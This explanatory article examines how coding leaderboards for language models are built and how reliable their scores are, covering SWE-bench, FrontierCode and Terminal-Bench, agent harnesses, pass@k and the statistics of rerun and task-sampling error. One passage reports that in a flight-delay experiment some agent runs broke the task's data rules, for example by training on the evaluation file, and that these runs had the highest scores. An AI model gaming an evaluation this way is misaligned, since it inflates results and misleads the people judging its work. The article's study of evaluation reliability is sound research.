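# Coding leaderboards for frontier language models: how the scores are produced and how well they predict performance in real software work

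## What is a coding leaderboard, and how does a model get a score on one?

A coding leaderboard ranks language models by how well they do on a fixed set of programming tasks. The tasks and the rules for grading them make up a benchmark. Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write and edit code as well as ordinary text, and the companies that build them now routinely publish coding scores when they release a model. Software does most of the grading, which makes it easy to test many models on the same tasks, but it also means that a score depends on many choices that the ranking doesn't show.

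The usual design goes back to *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which built its tasks from fixes that human programmers had already made.

### One task from start to finish

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, mostly on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug files an issue, a written report of the problem. A developer submits a fix as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it. Many merged pull requests give a benchmark maker both the fix and new tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the results.

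Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix. They discarded every pull request that caused installation or runtime errors or that didn't make at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

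OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it used a variable before giving it a value. The benchmark makers set the repository back to its state just before the fix. The model gets this old code and the text of the issue, but not the developer's fix, known as the reference solution, or the tests that came with it.

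A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software before it can work on a repository. This software is the agent harness, or scaffold. The harness sends the model the issue and a list of tools. When the model answers with a request to search the code for `kernS`, say, the harness carries out the search and sends back the result, and so on until the model declares the job done or the harness stops it. On the SymPy task a run (one complete attempt) might consist of finding the function, opening the file, reproducing the crash, changing a few lines and trying the input again. Harnesses differ in their tools. SWE-agent, a common one, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and has an editor that checks the code for errors, according to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

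The work takes place in a container, an isolated environment with the right versions of Python and every library the project needs. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team built a container-based grading system in 2024, partly because faulty installations had made tests fail regardless of what the model wrote.

After the run, the grading software applies the model's changes (the patch) to a copy of the repository and runs the hidden tests. There are two kinds:

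- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in. For the SymPy task, the test calls `kernS` on the input from the issue and requires the correct formula back.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developer's fix. They catch a patch that repairs the bug and breaks something else.

In the original SWE-bench, a task has 9.1 fail-to-pass tests on average, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing functionality still works. The model solves the task only if all of these tests pass.

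So a patch that is almost right gets no credit. In another task, the documentation generator Sphinx had a bug that made it ignore a configuration setting when it formatted a section headed "Other Parameters". SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained, edited the right function but wrote the code as if the setting were always on, so the patch failed a hidden test that switched the setting off.

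The benchmark score is then the share of tasks solved. Because a model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, careful testers run each task several times and average. With *T* tasks, *n* runs of each, and *c*ᵢ successful runs on task *i*, the score is

pass@1 = (1/*T*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ / *n*)

which estimates the share of tasks the model would solve in a single run. On a benchmark of 66 tasks with three runs each, a task that the model solves every time adds 1.5 points to the score, and a task it solves once in three adds half a point.

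A score measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains in its definitions. The first SWE-bench results show how limited a model is without a harness. In 2023, the researchers used a simple search method to pick out files, pasted them into one long prompt with the issue, and asked the model for a patch. The model could not open another file or run anything. Claude 2, the best of the models tested, solved 1.96% of the tasks, and only 43% of its patches were well-formed enough to apply to the code.

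### Who produces the scores

The scores published for a single benchmark come from the labs that build the models, the benchmark's makers, and outside evaluators who run the models again.

A lab publishes its scores in a launch table, with its new model in one column and older or rival models beside it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with such a table on 9 November 2026. The table's scores on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark of changes to open-source projects, were 49.1% for Fable, 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Franzen (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable ran at a reasoning effort of Xhigh and Carbon at Medium. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model computes before and while it acts, so the two models were not tested on equal terms. Vonk (2026) counted in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that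 seven of the table's fourteen rows had no score for at least one of these two rivals.

The lab, which wants to sell its model, controls the harness, the effort setting, the number of runs and the choice of benchmarks for that model's scores. It has less control over competitors' scores, which it often copies from other sources. Digital Applied (2026) reported that for the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic averaged its own scores over five runs at maximum effort and took competitors' figures from their published documents without rerunning the tests. Vonk writes that Anthropic measured every row of the November table itself, but the 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra is exactly the figure FrontierCode's maker had published two weeks earlier, so at least that score looks copied.

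A table of copied scores can compare models that were tested with different setups. In its June comparison, R&D World (2026) listed scores of 84.3% for Fable 5 and 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work done by typed commands. According to Agentpedia, OpenAI used its own harness, Codex CLI, while Anthropic used one named mini-SWE-agent. In 20.9% of the Fable runs, a safety filter was triggered and an older model, Opus 4.8, finished the task. These differences make the 0.9-point gap close to meaningless, even if both scores are accurate.

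Benchmark makers control the tasks and the grading, and on their own leaderboards they also control the runs. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, owns FrontierCode. For the first version, it ran each model five times at every available effort setting and reported the average at the best-scoring setting (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). This procedure treats all models alike, which isn't guaranteed in the score tables published at a model's launch. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

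A benchmark's maker wants it to be used and to stay hard, since labs lose interest in a benchmark that every model passes. Some makers also test their own models on their benchmarks, and a buyer should know about that conflict of interest. OpenAI selected the tasks of SWE-bench Verified and then tested its own models on them. Cognition, which makes FrontierCode, also trains a coding model, SWE-2. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises the model with its FrontierCode score. There is no sign in the published scores that Cognition tilts the benchmark toward SWE-2. When Cognition replaced version 1.1 with the harder 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models in its comparison.

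Independent evaluators run many models on existing benchmarks, using the same procedure for each model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, currently uses two coding benchmarks in its general index (a single number that combines several benchmarks). Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 132 tasks for FrontierCode 2.0 and 66 for Terminal-Bench 4.0, with three runs of each task. The evaluator decides how to run the models but uses the tasks as they are, so any fault in Cognition's grading criteria also affects the evaluator's results.

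Testing every model with the same procedure can still favor some of them. Brand and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, ran models on SWE-bench Verified with the same tools and found that some failed tasks because they often didn't call those tools properly. Labs train their models with particular harnesses in mind. An evaluator with no model to sell still needs access to the labs' models. Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) on the day OpenAI released the model, which is hard to do without the lab's cooperation beforehand.

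A lab's own score is probably the best guide to what its model can do in a setup that suits it. Leaderboards run by benchmark makers or evaluators are better for comparing models from different labs, because one party chose the test conditions for every model.

### From single functions to whole repositories

Before SWE-bench, the standard test was HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021. For each self-contained problem, the model reads a short description and writes a function, usually a few lines long. In SWE-bench, released in October 2023, the model instead edits real repositories that average 438,000 lines of code, and most of the difficulty is finding the right place to make the change.

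Scores rose as harnesses and models improved, and by August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of SWE-bench. Some of the remaining tasks were close to impossible because the issue left out something that the tests required. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. For the next year and a half, this was the coding score most people quoted. Anthropic says scores on it rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%.

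SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025, has harder tasks that require larger code changes, and models' scores on it were more spread out again. In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 80.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Doubts about the tests have since led OpenAI to retire SWE-bench Verified and have led to a retraction concerning SWE-Bench Pro.

By late 2026, launch announcements were using different benchmarks. Anthropic's November table for Fable 5.2 includes the coding benchmarks FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. It also reported results on FrontierCode 2.0, where Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*,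 which announced the earlier model of that name, included Terminal-Bench 4.0 among its headline charts.

The two benchmarks that Artificial Analysis uses test different things. A Terminal-Bench task gives the model a command line and a detailed specification. In one task from version 4.0, the model has to replace part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with code that gives the same answers at least 5,000 times faster. The instructions describe what the hidden tests will check. Each task is graded pass or fail, as in SWE-bench.

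FrontierCode instructions are short and leave much for the model to infer, as a request from a colleague might. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and their grading criteria. Some criteria are tests, and others are rubric items that a second language model judges, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. Some criteria are also blockers, meaning that a maintainer would reject a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the rubric items it satisfies.

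Coding benchmarks are now replaced very quickly. Cognition introduced FrontierCode in June 2026 and published version 2.0 on 27 October. Artificial Analysis already lists FrontierCode 1.1 as a legacy evaluation, along with Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### Level, trend and order

People use coding scores to judge what share of coding work a model can do, how fast models are improving, and whether one model is better than another. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

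Claims about level are the hardest to defend, because they depend on what "such work" means. In September 2026 the same model, SWE-2, scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 73.0% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE 1.1, 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4. The 95% on SWE-bench Verified likewise describes performance on that benchmark's 500 tasks. All are in Python, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. The developers who screened them judged that 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python repositories unaided. That seems fair, though the tasks are public and models have probably seen many of them in training. The score is not similar evidence that models can design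 a new system or work in a company's private code.

Fable's 49.1% on FrontierCode is an average mark, not the share of its runs that cleared every blocker. That share must be at least as high, because a solution that clears the blockers can still lose points on style.

Scores show a trend in ability only if the tasks and grading stay the same. When OpenAI moved from the full SWE-bench to the Verified subset, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2%, so a chart that joined the two series would show ability doubling when the model hadn't changed. Labs are now moving from benchmarks where they score 95% to benchmarks where they score 49%, which makes it easier to mistake a harder benchmark for a decline in ability. Even on fixed tasks, the harness tends to improve along with the model, so rising scores reflect progress in both. Still, scores on the same SWE-bench tasks climbed from 1.96% in 2023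 to 20% ten months later, which is much too large a gain for minor differences in method to explain.

Order can hold up where level does not. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for eight models on the old and new versions, each at its best effort setting:

| Model (maker) | FrontierCode 1.1 | Place | FrontierCode 2.0 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
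| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 (Meta) | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 |

Every score dropped by 9 to 27 points. The top two models kept their places, and apart from SWE-2, the only change in the relative order was that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which were 0.3 points apart on the old version, swapped places. A second round of runs on the same tasks might well reverse a gap that small. The 6.3-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 looks less likely to reverse, but how much less likely depends on the number of tasks and runs behind it.

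## How many tasks and runs does it take to tell two models apart?

FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, so Fable 5.2's lead of 6.3 points over GPT-6 Astra equals about eight tasks. Some results would flip if both models ran the benchmark again, and the scores would also change, probably by more, if Cognition had written 132 other tasks of the same kind. We can estimate the size of both changes statistically, and they are larger than a reader would expect from most launch tables.

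### Passing once, at least once, or every time

Suppose a model makes ten runs at one task and passes six. Its pass@1 on that task is 60%. Two related measures cover several runs: pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs passes, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* pass. With *n* runs and *c* passes, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

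where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things out of *a*, and zero if *b* is larger than *a*. For *k* = 3 there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. Four of these picks contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 96.7%. Twenty contain only passes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

Averaging over every set of three actual runs gives an unbiased estimate, because each set is a fair sample of what three runs do. Working from the 60% directly gives 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% for pass@3 and 0.6³ = 21.6% for pass^3, but both figures are biased. The 60% is an estimate from ten runs, and raising an estimate to a power biases the result. On average, this shortcut puts pass@k too low and pass^k too high.

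A model that passes six times in ten therefore scores high on pass@k and low on pass^k. Pass@k suits work where something can reliably pick out a good attempt. For example, a developer with a thorough test suite can ask for three patches and keep one that passes. Pass^k suits work that nobody checks afterwards, such as an agent's nightly updates to a company's software libraries. Most leaderboards rank by pass@1 because it fits the usual case of one request and one patch.

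Two models with the same pass@1 can still differ greatly in consistency. If one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, and another solves each task half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model's pass@3 and pass^3 are also 50%, while the second's are 87.5% and 12.5%.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measures how much choosing the best of several runs improves the score. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and the program was scored on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Keeping the best of three runs raised the median AUC by 0.0081 over a single run, nearly as much as the 0.0091 gained by moving to a larger model. The 0.0081 gain was calculated by excluding runs in which the agent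 broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation, before choosing the best. This happened in ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment, including the seven with the highest scores, so choosing by score alone would often have selected a run that broke the rules.

Running a whole benchmark several times and publishing the best total is bad practice, and is not the same as reporting pass@k. SWE-rebench, a leaderboard built on regularly refreshed GitHub tasks, warns that publishing the best run overstates a model's ability. If totals vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five will average 1.7 points above the model's true score.

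### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard way to think about the uncertainty in a score. It treats the benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a very large, imaginary collection of similar tasks. For a given model, each task has a pass rate *p*, the share of runs the model would pass if it repeated the task forever. The score can differ from the model's true average over the collection because the draw included too many easy or hard tasks (task-sampling error), or because the model was lucky or unlucky in its runs on each task (rerun error).

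A single run with pass rate *p* behaves like the toss of a weighted coin, whose variance is *p*(1−*p*). Averaging *n* runs divides that variance by *n*. It does nothing to the spread of the pass rates themselves. Averaging over *T* tasks divides everything by *T*, so

variance of the score = (1/*T*) × [variance of *p* + mean of *p*(1−*p*) / *n*]

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true value. About 95% of the time, the score is within two standard errors (more exactly 1.96) of the true value.

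Take a benchmark of 100 tasks on which a model always passes 40, never passes 40, and passes the remaining 20 half the time. The true score is 50%. Eighty tasks have a pass rate that is 0.5 away from this average, so the variance of *p* is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Only the 20 borderline tasks add any rerun variance, and the mean of *p*(1−*p*) is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The errors, in percentage points, are then:

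| Runs per task | Rerun error | Task-sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The two errors add as squares, so the total is less than their sum. Running each task four times instead of once costs four times as much and halves the rerun error, but it barely reduces the total error. Spreading the same 400 runs over 400 different tasks would have cut the total error to 2.5 points. Most of the repeats go to tasks whose result was already predictable, and passing an easy task for the tenth time doesn't show how many easy tasks are in the wider collection.

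Repeated runs help more when many tasks are borderline. In Miller's example, where pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four runs per task cut the variance in half, and unlimited runs cut it by two thirds. Miller advises against trying to get rid of rerun error by lowering the temperature, a setting for how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Doing so changes the model's behavior and can turn rerun variance into task variance. For example, the model might always pass a task that it used to pass 60% of the time, and never pass one that it used to pass 40% of the time.

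Whether task-sampling error matters depends on the claim. If a team runs the same 100 tasks every week to check that an update hasn't broken its agent, only the rerun error matters, because the team cares about those particular tasks. The same is true of the claim that one model beats another on SWE-bench Verified itself. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to a driving theory test whose questions are public, where the aim is to know those questions. Nearly all readers of a coding leaderboard want to know which model codes better in general, and the total error is the right one for that claim.

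Even the total is probably too small, because benchmark designers don't choose tasks at random. Scores on tasks from the same project tend to be correlated, so a model that is good at Django gains on nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. Miller's correction for such clusters accounts for how strongly scores within a group are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it increased the standard error by only a tenth. No formula covers generalizing from popular open-source Python projects to a bank's private Java code, which is a different collection of tasks.

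### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models have been run on the same tasks, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference between their scores on each task and computes the standard error of the mean difference. The simplest method instead treats the two overall scores as independent and combines their standard errors as the square root of SE_A² + SE_B². This wastes information, because a sample of tasks that happens to be hard is usually hard for both models, and the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

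When each model attempts each task once, the paired standard error of the gap between their scores can be estimated from the share of tasks on which their results differ. Suppose two models attempt 500 tasks and get different results on 50. Each of those 50 tasks contributes a difference of +1 or −1, and the other 450, which both models passed or both failed, contribute zero. The average squared difference is therefore 0.10, and when the gap is small the standard error is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 percentage points. If both models score around 80%, the unpaired calculation on the same results gives 2.5 points.

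A 2-point lead here means one model won 30 of the 50 disagreements and the other won 20. A fair coin tossed 50 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in five. So a 2-point lead from single runs is weak evidence that the leading model is better, even with pairing and one of the largest coding benchmarks in common use.

How many tasks would be enough? The usual standard asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the power of the test) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. To meet it, the real gap has to be 2.8 standard errors wide, which is 1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the power. For a 2-point gap and 10% disagreement,

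*T* = 2.8² × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960 tasks

which is nearly four times the size of SWE-bench Verified. For a 1-point gap the figure is 7,840, because halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks. Miller gets 969 questions for a 3-point gap under different assumptions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. The coding benchmarks now in favor have between 66 and 132.

More runs do help in a paired comparison, often much more than they help with a single score. The variance of the difference is

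(1/*T*) × [variance of (*p*_A − *p*_B) + mean of *p*_A(1−*p*_A) / *n* + mean of *p*_B(1−*p*_B) / *n*]

The first term no longer measures how much tasks differ in difficulty, only how much the two models differ in what they find difficult. For similar models it can be tiny. In the example with 100 tasks, running the same model twice would produce disagreement on half of the 20 borderline tasks. That is also 10% of the benchmark, and all of it comes from reruns. So the value of extra runs depends on what lies behind the 10%. For the 2-point gap, the number of tasks needed would be:

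| Runs per task | If reruns cause 80% of the variance | If reruns cause 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| 4 | 784 | 1,666 |
| 10 | 549 | 1,607 |
| Unlimited | 392 | 1,568 |

Wang measured both parts of the error for many model pairs on many benchmarks and found that the rerun part is usually larger. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two models in training that had started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model). The task part of the error was about a sixth of the rerun part. With one result per task, the better model led by 1.7 standard errors, which is not quite convincing. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to a convincing 3.5 standard errors.

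Sibling models like these should find the same tasks hard, so extra runs help about as much here as they can for any pair. Models from rival labs, with different training data, may well differ more in which tasks they find hard. Wang also analyzed pairs from the public SWE-bench leaderboard, but one result per task is only enough to estimate the total error, not how much comes from the choice of tasks and how much from variation between runs. It is therefore hard to say which column of the table applies to the comparison most readers care about, Anthropic's best model against OpenAI's. I expect the true figure to fall between the columns.

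Readers who have only the published scores can use a rule from Wang's data. With one run per task, the standard error of the difference between two models of similar strength is about equal to the standard error of a single score, √(*s*(1−*s*)/*T*), where *s* is the score and *T* is the number of tasks. For two models at 80% on 500 tasks, this is 1.8 points.

### How much coding agents vary from run to run

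*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest direct measurement. The researchers tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified: Qwen3-32B, a version of it tuned for coding called DeepSWE-preview (unrelated to the benchmark DeepSWE), and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses: nano-agent, a minimal harness of their own that no model could have trained with, and R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained. They tested each combination at the temperature the model's developers suggest and at temperature 0, which in theory removes all randomness. They ran each of the resulting twelve configurations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 task attempts.

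Within a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten totals differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for instance, averaged 23.9%, but one run scored 21.4% and another 26.4%. A research group that got the low result before a small change to its agent and the high result after it could have reported a 5-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

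Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation between runs. Qwen3-32B's scores in nano-agent had a standard deviation of 1.2 points at temperature 0, compared with 0.7 at its normal setting. The software that serves a model handles many requests at once and rounds its arithmetic differently depending on how it groups them, so the calculations differ slightly between runs even when the model always picks the most likely next word.

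Tiny differences between runs can change the outcome because an agent builds on everything it has already written. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of the same task token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and found that they typically split within the first 1% of tokens. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median split came at token 5 at the normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and later put its new method in the wrong place, causing a syntax error. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

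The study also shows how far apart the three pass measures are for real agents:

| Model and harness | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

DeepSWE-preview solves more than half of the benchmark's tasks at least once in five tries, but fewer than a sixth of them reliably.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend that evaluators run every task several times, report pass@k and pass^k next to pass@1, and work out beforehand how many runs they need. They calculate that, at the median standard deviation, detecting a 5-point improvement with 80% power takes two runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

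These run counts treat the 500 tasks as fixed. Nine runs can establish that one agent beats another by 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but not that it would do so on 500 other GitHub issues. The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the task-sampling error, which comes from the choice of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points at a score of 34.4% implies a task-sampling error of about 1.5 points. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the rerun error is 1.1 points and the task-sampling error about 1.9. More runs don't reduce the task-sampling error, although pairing results by task would remove part of it from a comparison. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), which used 20 runs per task on small subsets of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, states more explicitly that its intervals cover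 reruns on a fixed set of tasks and not the choice of tasks.

All three models in the 60,000-run study are far weaker than the current leaders, and some stronger models vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and then repeatedly extend 32 web applications, ran the full evaluation three times for each closed model. Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004. But the grades of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025, so the 0.001 difference between those two in the results is meaningless. *EvoWeb* acknowledges that three totals are also a poor basis for estimating a spread. Wang shows that evaluators can get a much better estimate from the same data by measuring the variation on each task and adding it up.

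When a team tests agents on one particular job, the variation between runs can be larger than the difference between agents. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each. The median pairing's standard deviation was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Separating them reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Three runs, often all that a team will try before it picks an agent, were enough to get a better program by keeping the best one but far too few to tell which agent was better. These numbers come from one machine-learning task and fairly small models, so they shouldn't be carried over to bug fixing.

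### What current leaderboards publish

Repeated runs have become normal on the newer boards. Epoch AI reports DeepSWE results from four runs of all 113 tasks. Its chart shows pass@1, and its data download includes the pass@4 rate and a run-to-run confidence interval. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) found that only 22 of the 113 tasks tracked the full score reasonably well from a single run, so four runs seem a sensible minimum for DeepSWE. Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five runs per task, according to Conn. Senior SWE-Bench moved to three runs in July 2026 and now reports pass@3 and pass^3. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) announced these changes and a panel of models as judges to make the grading less erratic. SWE-rebench gives a standard error and pass@5.

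Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* specifies three runs for each of 322 tasks across three benchmarks: FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of 124 questions about how existing code works. It explains in some detail how to average the runs but doesn't describe an error margin. The official SWE-bench board ranks entries by the percentage of tasks they resolve.

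The margins of error that some leaderboards print are rarely what a reader would assume. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a smaller version of the benchmark hosted at Princeton, the "confidence intervals" are the lowest and highest scores among a model's runs. Adding runs widens this range, whereas it would narrow a real confidence interval. Agents with a single run have no interval.

The Terminal-Bench margins look more rigorous. The archived leaderboard on *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, from the data company Snorkel AI, lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% ±1.8, Claude Fable 5 at 83.8% ±2.3 and GPT-5.5 at 83.2% ±2.2, each in its own lab's harness. Snorkel AI labels the margins for the previous version as 95% confidence intervals, and its *Agentic Coding* explains that those for version 4.0 reflect run-to-run variance. If the margins for 2.1 follow the same method, GPT-6 Astra's lead of 3.6 points over Fable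 5 is larger than run-to-run variance would explain, but Fable 5's lead of 0.6 points over GPT-5.5 could easily be due to that variance.

But 89 tasks are too few to estimate a model's success rate on similar tasks to within 2 points of 87%. With five runs per task, a margin that also allowed for the choice of tasks would be about ±6 points. Wang criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper for leaving this out of its margins, and the criticism seems right to me for readers who want to know about more than these 89 tasks. The omission matters less for ranking the models, because they all faced the same tasks, but the remaining error depends on which two models are compared and can't be worked out from the margins printed next to each. Two models from one family may need a much smaller gap to be told apart than two models with different strengths.

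Dropping easy tasks from a smaller benchmark also doesn't, by itself, make it better at telling two models apart. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench dropped tasks that every current model solved five times out of five, which spreads the scores out and saves money. But a task that both models always pass adds nothing to the difference between their scores or to the noise in that difference. Removing it increases the gap and the standard error by the same proportion, so the order is no more certain than before. The order becomes more certain only if the benchmark's maker spends the savings on more runs or new tasks.

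Wang's rule gives a rough estimate of how large a score gap must be for each benchmark to tell two models apart. The table below assumes that both models score around 50% and that half of the variance in their score difference comes from reruns. The second assumption is a guess between the two cases above.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task | Gap that passes a 5% test | Real gap needed for 80% power |
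|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 (Artificial Analysis) | 66 | 3 | 10 points | 14 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 5 | 8 points | 12 points |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 4 | 7 points | 10 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (Artificial Analysis) | 132 | 3 | 7 points | 10 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1 | 4 points | 6 points |

For models that score around 85%, the gaps needed to pass the test shrink by almost a third. An index can detect smaller gaps than its component benchmarks because it draws on more tasks. Under the same assumptions, a gap of about 5 points on the Coding Agent Index would pass the test. But the index gives its three benchmarks equal weight, so each Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as a FrontierCode task, and the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks cause about half of the index's uncertainty.

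A ranking also makes many comparisons at once. Nine models form 36 pairs, and even if all nine were equally good, a test at the 5% significance level would declare a winner in about two pairs on average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) corrected for this in a public comparison of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with thousands of questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. A coding leaderboard with a hundred tasks would probably separate fewer neighbors. It would be more honest to group models that the data can't separate than to give each its own rank.

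None of these margins accounts for differences in setup. Anthropic points out that a model with more memory or a longer time limit than another is in effect taking a different test. Even a hundred runs would not remove that advantage.

Suppose the FrontierCode 2.0 scores for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are both averages of five runs, as Cognition's were for the first version. The standard error of the difference is then a little over 3 points, so Fable's 6.3-point lead is about two standard errors, roughly the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Fable is probably the better model on tasks of this kind, at least in the setups used. Opus 5.5's 2.7-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in Cognition's own table is less than one standard error, and a new set of tasks could plausibly reverse it. Cognition could reduce this uncertainty without rerunning anything by publishing which models passed each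 task in each run. The tasks could stay private, because a grid of passes and failures with numbered rows wouldn't reveal their content.

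## How much of a score comes from the harness, the effort setting and the machine?

In early September 2026, Anthropic and Meta published very different scores for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists 26.9%, while the comparison table in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists 50.3%. Random variation between runs can't plausibly explain a gap of 23 points. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) suspects that the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring differed, or several of these together. The cause is clearer for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where Opus 5 has 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. According to an OpenAI footnote, Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading.

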